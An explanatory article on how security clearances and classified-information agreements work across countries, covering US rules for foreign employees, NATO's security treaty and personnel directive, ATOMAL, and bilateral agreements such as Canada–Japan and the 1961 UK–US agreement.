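# Security clearances and classified-information agreements in multinational programmes

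## What does a security clearance from one country count for in another?

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person or organisation may receive classified information (information that a government has formally marked as secret) up to a stated level. A personnel clearance applies to a named person, and a facility clearance applies to a company or laboratory site. Governments normally grant both to their own citizens and companies, under their own laws. Joint programmes strain this arrangement because people cleared in one country need secrets that belong to another. The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), the founding treaty for the combat aircraft that Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom are building together, has a separate chapter on security.

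A British engineer's security clearance does not transfer to a job with a US defence contractor, even on a joint programme. The engineer may hold a Security Check, the British clearance that allows access to foreign material up to SECRET under the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020). But non-US citizens do not qualify for a US clearance, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at US contractors. The most they can obtain is a Limited Access Authorization, which allows access up to Secret and covers a single programme or project.

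That authorisation is hard to get. Under the current US rule for contractors, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), the engineer must have unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs, and the contractor must have no cleared or clearable US citizen readily available. Before applying, the contractor needs either a written decision that the engineer may receive the information or an export licence from the State Department. The official responsible for the contract must endorse the application. US investigators then run the kind of background check they otherwise use for Top Secret, although the engineer will get access only up to Secret. DCSA asks the contractor to enclose the engineer's British clearance certificate "if available", but the British clearance supports the US investigation rather than replacing it.

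If the authorisation is granted, the engineer may see classified information from one programme that a US official has found releasable to the United Kingdom. The engineer may not see intelligence, atomic data or communications-security material. Information supplied by a third government is also excluded unless that government consents in writing. An Australian test report in the same project folder, for example, needs Australia's permission. To see NATO documents, the engineer needs a certificate from the British government, sent through official channels, and may then use them only for one named NATO contract. If the engineer reads a classified file outside the authorised scope, DCSA treats this as a compromise of classified information. The authorisation ends when the programme ends.

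The British clearance would count for more if the engineer stayed on a British payroll and went to the US site as a visitor. British officials would then certify the clearance to the US government in a request for visit, the form governments use for this purpose. A US agency would still decide what the host could disclose.

### Levels, and what a clearance permits

Governments classify information by the harm that its disclosure would do. US officials mark information CONFIDENTIAL if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, SECRET if they expect serious damage and TOP SECRET if they expect exceptionally grave damage, under the definitions in the eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions*. Other countries have similar systems, sometimes with a level missing or added. The table compares NATO's levels with US and British practice. COSMIC is NATO's prefix for its highest level.

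| NATO level | US equivalent | How the UK protects it | British clearance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | Top Secret | As TOP SECRET | Developed Vetting |
| NATO SECRET | Secret | As SECRET | Security Check |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | Confidential | Generally as SECRET; the UK has no such level | Security Check |
| NATO RESTRICTED | None | As OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, with some extra controls | None |

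Mismatches between countries' classification levels affect daily work. Britain handles a partner's CONFIDENTIAL papers as SECRET, so the UK government warns its officials not to demand a SECRET clearance from foreign colleagues who want to read their own country's CONFIDENTIAL material. A few governments require a personnel clearance even for RESTRICTED material, but Britain does not issue clearances at that level. Canada has dropped the Restricted level but must still protect other countries' Restricted information. In *Chapter 9* of its manual for contractors, Public Services and Procurement Canada therefore tells companies to write the country of origin beside the marking, as in "Restricted (Italy)".

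A clearance at the right level makes a person eligible for access to classified information but does not entitle them to see any particular file. The US rule in the eCFR lets a contractor give an employee access only if the government has found the employee eligible and the employee has signed a non-disclosure agreement and has a need-to-know. Need-to-know means that the person's task requires the information, and whoever lawfully holds the information decides whether it does. For example, an engineer cleared to SECRET who works on landing gear is not entitled to see SECRET radar data.

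A US contractor also cannot give staff access above the level of its own facility clearance, so a highly cleared engineer who moves to a firm without one cannot simply continue the same classified work there. In Britain, a company needs a facility clearance if it will handle or store material at CONFIDENTIAL or above on its own site, and the government will not start the process merely because the company asks.

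All of this is subject to originator control, under which whoever created classified information decides who else may receive it, even after it has crossed a border. Britain, for instance, may use a partner's classified information only for the purpose for which the partner sent it, unless the partner agrees to other uses. The rule also applies to access by individuals. If a Spanish citizen at a British firm needs French SECRET material, the firm will usually need prior written approval from France. Under the British guide, access to TOP SECRET material is expected to be limited to people who hold the nationality of one of the two countries and no other. Public Services and Procurement Canada likewise bars companies from showing a third nation's information to holders of foreign clearances until that nation approves in writing.

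Companies also have little freedom to release secrets on their own. A British firm needs approval under the UK government's *Form 680 policy and guidance* before it releases classified defence material to a foreign entity. Since 16 August 2024, the same procedure has also covered material under the US arms-export regulations.

All these permissions pass through government offices. Each country names a national security authority, which is responsible to other countries for protecting their secrets and for the clearances of its own country's people. In Britain this is the Government Security Group in the Cabinet Office, which also sets the policy for international exchanges, as its *Exchanging classified information internationally* explains. The authority need not do the vetting itself. British vetting officers work for a separate service, UK Security Vetting, and the Ministry of Defence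 houses a second authority that deals with industry. Canada's industrial authority is in its procurement department. A company cannot vouch for its own engineer to a foreign government, however good its records, because the foreign government wants that assurance from another government.

### Why clearance is a national decision

Canada's agreement with Ukraine defines a personnel clearance as one party's determination that someone is eligible under that party's own laws and regulations. The agreement gives each country a reason to trust the other's decisions, but it does not create a joint body to make those decisions.

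The country of citizenship usually does the vetting, even when the job is abroad, partly because a vetting office can search its own state's police and security-service files. For years an applicant spent elsewhere, it depends on foreign governments, which may be slow to answer or may withhold information. US rules for non-citizens are consistent with this. Applicants for a Limited Access Authorization who have lived outside the United States in the past ten years may have to complete separate forms for the countries concerned. Under the eCFR, non-citizens cannot get temporary access while their investigation is under way, though US citizens can.

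Governments can share records more easily than judgements about loyalty. The US test is whether access is "clearly consistent with U.S. national security interests". British guidance lets dual nationals who hold British citizenship see a partner's secrets without the partner's prior approval, provided that they have no actual or potential conflict of loyalty. Each government is assessing loyalty to itself. When British officers clear the engineer, they conclude that the engineer will protect British interests. The US government also wants to know whether the engineer would keep an American secret from the British government, and the British finding offers little assurance of that, however thorough the investigation.

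Partners still have reason to trust one another. Section 3 of Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence to disclose confidential information from another state or an international organisation if the disclosure is damaging. A partner that sends secrets to Britain can therefore rely on British criminal law as well as the engineer's good character.

Countries also control when vetting may begin. Britain will consider a request for international purposes only if it falls under an existing agreement, arrangement or understanding with the partner, according to the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021). Someone must also confirm that the job requires access. There is an exception for companies still bidding on a contract, but they need written confirmation from the foreign government or international organisation that runs it.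 The US rule forbids contractors to build up "a cache of cleared employees". So an engineer cannot collect clearances in advance to become more employable abroad, and a joint programme cannot easily prepare a reserve of cleared staff before it knows which posts it must fill.

### Three meanings of reciprocity

Reciprocity means accepting another authority's clearance decision for a given purpose without repeating the investigation. Officials and commentators use the word for arrangements that differ widely in scope, so a promise of "reciprocity" in a joint programme means little until someone specifies the arrangement.

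Within one country, reciprocity means that agencies accept each other's vetting. US agencies work under the Security Executive Agent's *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (2018), a directive in effect since 9 November 2018. As DCSA (2021) summarises it, the receiving agency accepts the earlier background investigation, the official judgement on its results and the active clearance. This kind of reciprocity is the easiest to justify, because the agencies serve one government and ask about loyalty to the same state, but it doesn't help the British engineer.

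Between governments, reciprocity usually takes the form of a security assurance, in which one government confirms in writing to another that a person or site holds a clearance, or that it will protect the information it receives. An assurance has a stated purpose. For example, Canada's procurement department uses it to confirm that a foreign organisation and its staff meet the security requirements of a particular contract or bid. According to the Government of Canada's *International contract security requirements*, this service is available for people cleared in countries that have a bilateral security instrument with Canada, and the applicant must supply the contract number. DCSA has US contractors verify a foreign firm's facility clearance again every year.

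An assurance can replace a second investigation for a visitor, but it has counted for less for a foreigner whom a US contractor wants to employ. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014), in a text since replaced, let US officials use the home government's certificate towards a Limited Access Authorization only if the applicant met all the other investigative requirements. In either case, the receiving government still decides which information to release, and this can be the slow part. Canada warns that its disclosure reviews may take several months. The arrangement is deliberately cautious, and limits the damage from a partner's poor vetting to the contracts and visits for which the host accepted it. However, the engineer needs new paperwork with every change of contract.

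The US, British and Canadian procedures described here do not provide full mutual recognition, a standing rule that a clearance from any participating country counts in all the others. Under such a rule, the British engineer's Security Check would have the same standing in the United States as a US Secret clearance, with no separate assurance for each contract. NATO members vet to common minimum standards, but Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Chapter 10* states that a Canadian clearance does not automatically give access even to NATO's own classified information, for which the employee also needs a briefing and a need-to-know.

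Mutual recognition of clearances would settle only whether a British engineer is trustworthy enough to see SECRET files. Whoever holds a file would still have to judge whether the engineer needs it for the task, and the government that created the file could still refuse to release it to British citizens.

Export licences and work visas are legal requirements separate from security clearances. US law treats the transfer of controlled technical data to a foreign person as an export even when both people are in the same American laboratory, and neither a Limited Access Authorization nor an approved visit replaces a required licence. Immigration law governs visas, so an engineer with every security permission may still be unable to start work.

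## What must NATO members accept from one another?

NATO members have in effect agreed to trust one another's vetting for the alliance's secrets, but not for their national secrets. The British engineer's clearance, which counted for little at a US contractor, would therefore be more useful at a NATO agency. The agency would ask the British authorities to confirm the clearance rather than vet the engineer itself. Once they confirmed it, the agency could give the engineer access to NATO SECRET files, including papers contributed by other allies, but this would not help the engineer get access to purely American files.

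This arrangement rests on a short treaty, the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security of Information*, which the allies concluded in Brussels in March 1997. The current version of NATO's main security policy, C-M(2002)49-REV1 of November 2020, reproduces the treaty as Enclosure A. Under the treaty, each state must clear its own nationals before their official duties give them access to information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. Each must also help with other members' vetting on request, and none may pass the information outside NATO without the originator's consent.

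The treaty does not require members to honour one another's clearances, but the allies get almost the same result by having each state vet its own people. A NATO headquarters must ask Portugal whether a Portuguese officer is trustworthy, and Portugal sends its conclusion without the evidence. NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security*, which the alliance's Security Committee issued in November 2020, sets out the detailed rules and binds all members.

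### How the rules came about

Allied governments had divided the work this way long before 1997. They adopted a first security agreement in 1952 and carried it over into a fuller set of rules in 1955. NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, a version of those rules amended in 1974, had each nation clear its own nationals and send a certificate to the command where they would serve. The investigation behind the certificate could be no more than three years old at the time of appointment for soldiers and officials on secondment, and no more than nine months old for everyone else.

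Those rules also reflected the Cold War. Vetting officers had to look especially closely at applicants with any connection to nationals of Communist countries, and staff needed a briefing before even an airport stopover in such a country. In 1980, officials proposed replacing "Communist countries" with "countries with special security risks" in NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1980), partly so that they could add countries to the list later.

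Members were slow to ratify the 1997 treaty. The US depositary record shows that the *Agreement* entered into force for Canada and the United States in August 1998, but Britain became a party only in December 2003 and Spain in August 2007, when Iceland and Italy had signed but not ratified. Sweden joined NATO in March 2024 and became a party on 2 August that year, according to the Swedish foreign ministry's edition of the text (Utrikesdepartementet, *Avtal mellan parterna i nordatlantiska fördraget om informationssäkerhet*, 2024). The delays probably did little harm among the older members, because the treaty replaced the 1952 and 1955 text only for states that had become parties.

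The treaty is still in force. The official Dutch edition, Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tussen de Partijen bij het Noord-Atlantisch Verdrag inzake de beveiliging* (1997), showed no changes as of February 2026. The November 2020 versions of the policy and the personnel directive appear to be the latest public ones.

### The minimum investigation

The directive sets minimum requirements for the investigation behind each clearance, and members may exceed them. The table gives the main ones. For young applicants, enquiries need only go back to the age of 18.

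| NATO level | Period the enquiries must cover | Minimum checks | Longest validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO RESTRICTED | None | NATO requires no clearance | Not applicable |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO SECRET | Last 5 years | Questionnaire; identity and citizenship; security, criminal and police records | 10 years |
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | Last 10 years, or 7 with interviews | The same, plus finances, education, employment, military service and interviews | 7 years |

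Staff who handle only NATO RESTRICTED papers must have a need-to-know, receive a security briefing, and acknowledge their responsibilities in writing or in another form they cannot later deny. Staff who handle papers at higher classification levels must meet the same conditions and also hold a clearance.

For COSMIC TOP SECRET, the highest level, investigators interview people who can give an unbiased account of the applicant. They also interview the applicant, especially if the first enquiries turned up something adverse. The text lists these interviews as requirements, but its 10-year period makes sense only if some countries grant the clearance without them.

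A NATO SECRET clearance in its tenth year may be based on checks completed a decade earlier. In the meantime, the alliance relies largely on employers to notice problems, and they must report relevant security concerns to the authority that issued the clearance. The directive also recommends requiring cleared staff to report changes in their personal circumstances, particularly those with the top level of clearance or a sensitive post.

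If an applicant's years abroad leave gaps in the enquiries, the directive requires investigators to make up for them by other means, which may include asking the countries where the applicant lived or worked. The treaty obliges NATO members such as Norway and Greece to cooperate, but not countries outside the alliance, such as Singapore and Brazil.

### What national law decides

Vetting officers must consider fourteen matters under the directive. They include espionage and terrorism, criminal convictions, alcohol abuse, illegal drug use, serious debt or unexplained wealth, lies on the security questionnaire, and relatives through whom a foreign intelligence service could apply pressure. National law governs how officers assess each one. The directive gives no thresholds, such as how large a debt or how recent a conviction must be to count against someone.

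Some of the criteria vary in meaning between countries. Canada legalised recreational cannabis in 2018 while other allies still ban it, so using it may count as illegal drug use in one member state but not in another. Abuse of legal drugs counts against an applicant too. National law also determines whether officers look into the applicant's family. Debt, or a spouse whom a foreign intelligence service might pressure, need not rule out an applicant whose own loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability are otherwise beyond dispute.

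National law also determines whether ministers, members of parliament and judges need a clearance. A minister from one ally may read NATO secrets without vetting if the minister has a need-to-know and has had a security briefing, while another ally vets ministers in the same post.

Dual nationals get similar latitude. The directive calls for "special attention" to applicants with more than one nationality, one of which may be from outside NATO. But if the clearance authority is satisfied that the applicant has no actual or potential conflict of loyalty, it has no apparent reason to refuse. A Canadian who also holds Brazilian citizenship can therefore be eligible for COSMIC TOP SECRET. Canada decides how much evidence of undivided loyalty to require.

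Two members can apply the directive to the same facts, reach opposite decisions and both comply with it. The minimum standards make the investigations comparable but do much less for the decisions. A host nation may have to work with someone its own officers would have denied clearance, and the directive has no procedure for it to reopen the other state's decision or read the file behind it.

### How one authority tells another

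Anyone who attends a meeting, course or conference at NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above needs confirmation of their security clearance. This goes through official channels, normally from the national security authority to the NATO body concerned. Delegates may carry it by hand only in exceptional circumstances. Authorities can use a standard form or a request for visit, and for urgent missions they can contact the NATO body's security office directly by other means.

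The standard confirmation form is about a page long. It lists the person's name, date and place of birth and nationality, the government that granted the clearance, the highest level it covers and the date the confirmation expires. The confirming authority declares that the clearance meets NATO's rules and adds its contact details. The form has a space for remarks but no field for the findings of the investigation. NATO bodies can check the sender against a list of competent authorities in each member state.

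A NATO body also needs confirmation of a person's clearance before employing them or taking them on secondment. If the person does not start within 12 months of being issued a new clearance for the post, the body must ask their home authority to confirm that the clearance is still valid. It must ask again if the person has gone 12 months without working for NATO or a member government. For example, a French official who leaves the defence ministry to work at a bank for a year and a half cannot return to a NATO post on the old confirmation.

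Only the home authority can decide whether a person keeps a clearance after adverse information comes to light. If it suspends or revokes the clearance, it must tell the employing body immediately, and that body must deny the person access to NATO classified information. Everyone who received a confirmation of the clearance must also be told. This last step could be the weak point, because the directive leaves clearance records with the individual nations and NATO employers, and somebody has to trace who received the earlier confirmations. The person remains responsible for protecting the classified information they have already seen.

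The 1974 rules gave a nation more choice when it learned something troubling about one of its nationals at a NATO command. It could either withdraw the clearance or share the information with the command's security staff "in so far as national security permits". A nation that learned something troubling about another member's national was supposed to tell that member.

### When the clearance is late

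Clearance renewals take longer than the directive first suggests, because several governments may have to search their records. For a NATO employee, the agency compares the new questionnaire with its files and sends the results to the employee's home authority. That authority can then ask the agency's host country, and any other ally where the employee has lived, to check their records.

If the old clearance expires first, the NATO body must ask the home authority for an extension or, where national law allows one, a temporary clearance. It may also let the employee keep working if it obtains confirmation that the renewal is under way, accepts the risk itself and reviews the decision every six months. The directive doesn't limit the number of reviews, so in principle an employee could handle NATO classified information for years on an expired clearance.

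New staff can get an interim clearance if their own country issues such clearances and sees no apparent risk. Someone who already holds a clearance can start provisionally in a post that requires a higher one if the vetting has begun and they have no record of serious or repeated security breaches.

Narrower exceptions cover single tasks. A person may see specific documents one level above their clearance if a supervisor justifies it in writing and an officer of at least one-star rank, or a civilian equivalent, approves. If the need lasts longer than six months, the person must get the higher clearance. Interpreters without the right clearance, even from outside NATO, may work with specific material up to COSMIC TOP SECRET when the task requires a native speaker. In wartime or a crisis, nations and NATO bodies may give classified information to people without the required clearance if this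 is absolutely necessary and there are no reasonable doubts about them.

These exceptions make the NATO system more flexible than the US rules for foreign employees, but they also shift some of the risk to the allies. When a NATO agency lets an employee keep working with an expired clearance, it may expose information in its files that any ally has supplied. The agency makes this decision, and the directive does not require it to consult those allies.

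### Atomic and signals intelligence

An ordinary NATO SECRET clearance does not give access to every NATO SECRET file. The confirmation form has a separate entry for special categories such as ATOMAL (atomic information), BOHEMIA (communications intelligence) and CRYPTO (cryptographic material). The 1974 rules required people who regularly handled NATO's most sensitive cryptographic keys to have specific authorisation under separate instructions from the Military Committee, the alliance's senior military body.

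More is public about ATOMAL. The US Defense Department's *NATO Security Briefing II* defines it as US atomic information released to NATO by the United States and British atomic information released by Britain. ATOMAL has had its own treaty since 1964. The Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, printed the technical and security annexes in *Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag, tot samenwerking* (2020).

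A person's own government still makes the clearance decision under the security annex, but the United States keeps far more control over its atomic information than an originator has over ordinary NATO papers. Only the US government may approve a change in the information's classification. Nobody may copy a Secret or Top Secret document without US approval, except in an emergency. By 31 March each year, every recipient must send the United States a list of the atomic documents it received in the previous year, a record of where they went and a certificate that staff have physically counted all the documents it holds. NATO inspectors visit at least once every twelve months, and the United States gets their reports. US security teams may also examine how other members protect the information.

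The annex is also stricter about nationality. When the United States gives atomic information to a member state, only that state's own cleared nationals may see it. A Dutch engineer in a Belgian ministry could not read atomic information that the United States had given to Belgium, even with the right level of clearance. Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Security Annex to the Agreement between the Parties* lists the states that have joined a later amendment, so some of these 1964 details may have changed.

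Joining NATO does not automatically make a state a party to the atomic agreement. Finland joined the alliance in April 2023 but ratified the agreement only in June 2024, according to *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for co-operation* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Sweden followed on 29 October 2024, almost three months after it became a party to the general security agreement, as Utrikesdepartementet's *Avtal mellan parterna i nordatlantiska fördraget om samarbete avseende nukleär information* (2024) shows. The atomic agreement's technical annex rules out any transfer of information on military reactors or naval nuclear propulsion, so allies that want to build a nuclear-powered submarine together need another legal basis.

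### Outsiders, and secrets outside NATO

Originator control is looser inside NATO than in the national arrangements described earlier. If France contributed a SECRET document to NATO, the 1974 rules allowed it to circulate within the alliance on a need-to-know basis without consulting France. The document still belonged to France, and the originator could name the first recipients. The 1997 treaty likewise requires the originator's consent for disclosure outside the alliance.

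NATO's rules restrict what members can share in programmes that include non-members. Japan is outside NATO, so British and Italian officials on the Global Combat Air Programme could not show a Japanese colleague a NATO SECRET threat assessment until its originator agreed. A Japanese clearance would not change that, however careful the vetting. The 1974 rules restricted even NATO UNCLASSIFIED papers, which members could release to outsiders only if this did not harm the alliance's interests.

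One exception allows citizens of non-member states to have access to NATO classified information if they serve as fully integrated staff in a member's armed forces or government. An Australian officer in a British headquarters, for instance, may get access for a specified NATO operation, mission, activity or programme. Britain must be willing to share its own classified information of a similar type and level with Australia. The officer needs a clearance from a process at least as rigorous as NATO's, and Britain must have enough legal authority over the officer to punish mishandling. The exception does not cover ATOMAL or the other special categories. Permanent residents of Canada do not need it, because the directive treats them as NATO nationals even if they hold no NATO member's citizenship.

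The treaty also applies only to classified information that NATO produces or that a member submits to NATO, and to national information that one member gives another in support of a NATO programme, project or contract. If France and Germany develop a tank together outside NATO, the treaty does not protect the drawings they exchange, even if both countries have vetted their engineers to NATO standards. The treaty text on Overheid.nl leaves members free to make other agreements for such information.

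## What do bilateral security agreements add?

Bilateral security agreements cover much of what the NATO treaty leaves out. In each, two governments promise to protect each other's classified information. They agree which of their markings correspond, who may read the other side's files and what each must do after a leak. France and Germany can use one to protect the drawings for a tank they develop outside NATO, and Canada can use one to protect papers it sends to Japan. Such agreements do not normally oblige either government to share anything.

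NATO allies also sign these agreements with each other. Britain and Hungary signed one in October 2023, although they already exchanged classified information through the alliance. Nusrat Ghani (2024), then Britain's Minister for Europe, told a House of Lords committee that such a treaty gives the parties "additional reassurances" about how each will protect what it receives.

Countries use different names for these agreements. The United States has General Security of Information Agreements (GSOIAs) and General Security of Military Information Agreements (GSOMIAs). According to the UK government, Britain has two kinds. The Cabinet Office negotiates General Security Agreements, which are treaties, for all departments. The Ministry of Defence negotiates Defence Security Arrangements, which cover only defence information and are often memoranda of understanding rather than treaties.

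### What Canada and Japan agreed

Canada and Japan signed their agreement in Tokyo on 8 July 2025. It took effect on 15 January 2026, when the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes in Ottawa, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Entry into force of the Japan-Canada Agreement on the Security of Information* (2026). The full text has 23 articles and is published in the Canada Treaty Series as *Agreement Between the Government of Canada and the Government of Japan* (2026).

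Under Article 1, the agreement does not oblige either government to exchange information. If Japan wants a Canadian radar design, Canada still decides whether to release it. The Japan Times noted at the signing that the deal did not authorise any exchange or specify what the two sides would share. Transferring equipment required another treaty, which the two governments signed in January 2026 (Government of Canada, *Minister McGuinty signs an Equipment and Technology Transfer Agreement with Japan*, 2026).

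The agreement covers information in any form, including conversations, documents and hardware. It also covers what Canada calls Protected information, which is sensitive but outside the national-security classifications. Japan has no such category, so Article 5 matches each Protected level to a Japanese one. The table lists these equivalents beside those Canada accepted from Ukraine in the Canada Treaty Series' *Agreement Between Canada and Ukraine on the Mutual Protection of Classified Information* (2026).

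| Canadian marking | Japanese equivalent | Ukrainian equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | Gokuhi (Kimitsu) or Tokutei Himitsu (Kimitsu) | Osoblyvoi vazhlyvosti ("of special importance") |
| SECRET | Gokuhi or Tokutei Himitsu | Tsilkom taiemno ("completely secret") |
| CONFIDENTIAL | Hi or Juyo Keizai Ampo Joho | Taiemno ("secret") |
| PROTECTED C | Protected as Gokuhi or Tokutei Himitsu | Tsilkom taiemno |
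| PROTECTED B | Protected as Hi | Taiemno |
| PROTECTED A | Protected as Hi | Dlia sluzhbovoho korystuvannia ("for official use") |

Without such a table, a translator could easily choose the wrong marking. The Ukrainian marking that literally means "secret" corresponds to Canada's CONFIDENTIAL, one level lower than the word suggests. Japan has two sets of markings at most levels because different laws and rules govern different kinds of secret. The equivalents also affect who can read a file. Japan treats a Canadian PROTECTED A document, the least sensitive kind, like a CONFIDENTIAL one, so only people with a personnel clearance may read it there.

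Article 7 requires the receiving government to give the information the same protection as its own information at the corresponding level. It also applies originator control, so the receiver needs the sender's written approval to use the information for a new purpose or pass it on. For example, if Canada sends Japan a sonar report for a joint exercise, the Japanese navy cannot use it to design a new submarine unless Canada agrees in writing. The receiver must also comply with any other limits the sender sets in writing.

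### Assurances for people and sites

Before a Japanese official shows a Canadian engineer a file marked Tokutei Himitsu, Article 8 requires Japan to obtain an assurance from the responsible Canadian authority. That authority must confirm that the engineer has a need-to-know and holds a clearance at SECRET or above.

Japan has less basis for judging a Canadian clearance than a NATO headquarters would. The Canada–Japan agreement requires each government to consider "all relevant information" about whether the person is trustworthy and reliable, and to make a decision consistent with the interests of national security. Unlike NATO's directive, it sets no minimum period for enquiries and lists no records that officers must search. Security officials may visit the other country to see how its procedures work, but only if both governments consent.

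The Canada–Japan agreement has looser rules on third countries' citizens than some other agreements. Ghani explained that the Britain–Hungary agreement requires the originator's consent before anyone who is neither British nor Hungarian sees information equivalent to UK SECRET or TOP SECRET. The Canada–Japan agreement has no such rule, and its definition of a third party excludes anyone who has a clearance, a need-to-know and access through a contractor under Article 17. A French citizen whom Canada had cleared to work for a Canadian contractor could therefore apparently see Japanese files without Japan's separate approval, unless Japan had restricted those files by nationality when it sent them.

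Article 17 requires a government to make sure that a contractor's site can protect the other side's information before passing it to the contractor. Government officials must inspect the site initially and periodically, and must ensure that someone there is responsible for security and that the site keeps a register of cleared staff. If the contractor's engineers use a Japanese file to write a new report, they must mark and protect the report at a level comparable to the file's.

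However, the agreement does not mention facility clearances, and it has no procedure for one government to ask the other whether a company is cleared. It defines a contractor as a person or firm working for the receiving government. The agreement with Ukraine is more useful to industry because it also covers information that a Canadian company sends directly to a Ukrainian one. Each government must answer the other's questions about a contractor's clearances within eight working days, unless they agree on another deadline. If the contractor has no suitable clearance, the government that asked can request an assessment to decide whether to grant one.

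Canada and Japan may fill some of these gaps later. Article 19 requires them to conclude a more detailed procedural arrangement and allows individual agencies to add their own.

### Transfers, leaks and termination

Information must travel between the two governments through official channels. Paper documents go in two sealed envelopes. The inner one shows the classification and the recipient's address, and the outer one does not show that the contents are classified. The final recipient signs a receipt, which goes back to the sender. Electronic transfers need encryption suited to the classification level. Article 9 requires the host government to approve a request for visit before any visit that involves classified information.

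If one side loses the other's information, or has grounds to suspect a leak, Article 18 requires it to investigate, inform the other government promptly and fully, and then report in writing on the results and on what it has done to prevent another leak. The agreement does not provide for compensation or a court, and the two governments must resolve any dispute by consulting each other.

National law also limits these promises, because each side must follow the agreed terms for protecting the other's information only as far as they are consistent with its own laws. If a new Japanese law weakened the protection of Canadian files, Japan would have to notify Canada, and the two would discuss amending the agreement.

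A government that loses confidence in its partner can stop sending information at once, because it never had a duty to send any. Ending the agreement takes longer, because it renews automatically each year unless one side gives notice at least ninety days before the year ends, in practice by mid-October. Even after termination, both governments must continue to protect what they have already received.

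### The 1961 agreement and the secret ones

The agreement between Britain and the United States dates from 14 April 1961. Under its forerunner, a 1950 text published by the US Department of State, each government had to seek the other's consent before giving a third country information that the other had produced alone or that they had produced together. Each could still release its own information. The text also made allowances for the Commonwealth, letting Britain and Canada exchange some classified military information without asking Washington first. The Canada–Japan agreement, by contrast, contains no standing exception for particular third countries.

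The 1961 agreement has lasted partly because officials could add to it. A later agreement on joint activities, published by the UK Government, applies the 1961 rules "as amended" together with an Industrial Security Annex of 18 April 1984. Officials also use the 1961 agreement to accredit British government sites that handle American equipment under a separate defence trade treaty, as the UK Government's *UK US Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020) explains. The Netherlands and the United States built up their rules similarly. They concluded a general agreement in August 1960, and the Dutch Government's *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990) set out newer procedures under it.

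The 1961 agreement is most useful to the British engineer for work in Britain. In a diplomatic note of August 2011, the US Department of State recorded that employees with the appropriate British clearance may access classified American defence equipment and technical data in accordance with the agreement. So if the United States releases a missile drawing to the engineer's British employer, the engineer can work on it with a Security Check, without a US clearance. The same engineer would need a Limited Access Authorization to do similar work as an employee of a US contractor.

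According to the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the US rule for contractors, bilateral security agreements require each government to protect the other's classified information to substantially the same degree as the other does. They also limit its use and its transfer to third parties. They do not commit either government to share information or authorise US officials to release it. They do help a partner qualify for classified American weapons, because US arms-export law requires the recipient government to agree to protect those weapons.

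Companies are not parties to these agreements, so their contracts must impose the obligations. When a US company gives classified work to a foreign firm, the rule requires it to include standard clauses in the contract. Under these clauses, the foreign firm must report any suspected leak to its own government's security authorities and get written US consent before passing the information to a subcontractor in a third country. It must also put much the same clauses into its own subcontracts.

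There is no full public list of these agreements. According to the eCFR, some foreign governments have asked for confidentiality, which prevents the United States from naming its partners. Some of the agreements are themselves classified, although US contractors can consult them for official purposes. Published lists can also be incomplete. In March 2020 the UK government listed eight General Security Agreements in force, with Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Luxembourg, Poland and Spain, but left out the 1961 agreement with the United States, even though British guidance issued the same month relied on it. A company planning a joint bid may therefore have to ask its government whether the countries involved have an agreement.

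### Sharing without an agreement

Britain does not need a treaty to exchange classified information with another government. Ghani wrote that departments assess the risk each time, whether or not a treaty exists. They may then share the information in full, remove the most sensitive parts or refuse. In this respect, an agreement changes little for two foreign ministries that already trust each other and exchange a few papers a year.

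A security agreement matters much more to companies. A British firm may bid for and win a classified contract from a foreign government that has no security agreement or arrangement with Britain. But the UK government then has no obligation to clear the firm's site or staff, though it can offer advice and support, so the firm could end up with a contract it cannot carry out. If there is an agreement, the UK government will consider clearing the site once the foreign customer formally asks.

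An agreement for a single project can be enough. Britain accepts one as a basis for bidding. Where no general agreement exists, the US Defense Department has allowed officials to put the security terms into the agreement that sets up a joint programme. This may be quicker for two governments that want to build one radar, but they will have to negotiate again for the next project.

Some international organisations are stricter. NATO policy requires a security agreement before a firm outside the alliance can receive a classified NATO contract. The European Commission states that the EU can share its classified information with a non-member country only case by case, and only if the EU has a dedicated security agreement with that country. Britain needed such an agreement after it left the EU. The two sides signed it on 30 December 2020 and began applying it provisionally on 1 January 2021.

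### How long an agreement takes

The Canada–Japan agreement took more than three years from the decision to negotiate until it came into force. The two foreign ministers agreed on 11 October 2022 to open official talks (Jiji Press, *Japan, Canada Adopt Action Plan on Free, Open Indo-Pacific*, 2022) and hoped to finish "as soon as possible" (Shephard Media, *Canada, Japan deepen defence ties in face of Chinese threats*). The two countries signed the agreement almost two years and nine months later, and it took effect six months after that.

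Japan's existing law on specially designated secrets, the source of the marking Tokutei Himitsu, mainly concerned defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism. A new law took effect in May 2025 and extended vetting to people who handle sensitive economic information, such as weaknesses in supply chains or critical infrastructure. Japan needs a legal way to clear people before it can promise that only cleared people will see a partner's files. The new law's marking, Juyo Keizai Ampo Joho, appears in the agreement that Japan and Canada signed less than two months later.

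The timing suggests that the negotiators may have waited for the law, but Japan did not need it to conclude such an agreement. By October 2022 it had signed information-security agreements with nine countries and institutions, according to Jiji Press. The Diplomat's *Japan-Canada Sign Security of Information Agreement* (2025) lists the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia among its partners. The new law probably widened what Canada and Japan could cover, especially in commercial technology.

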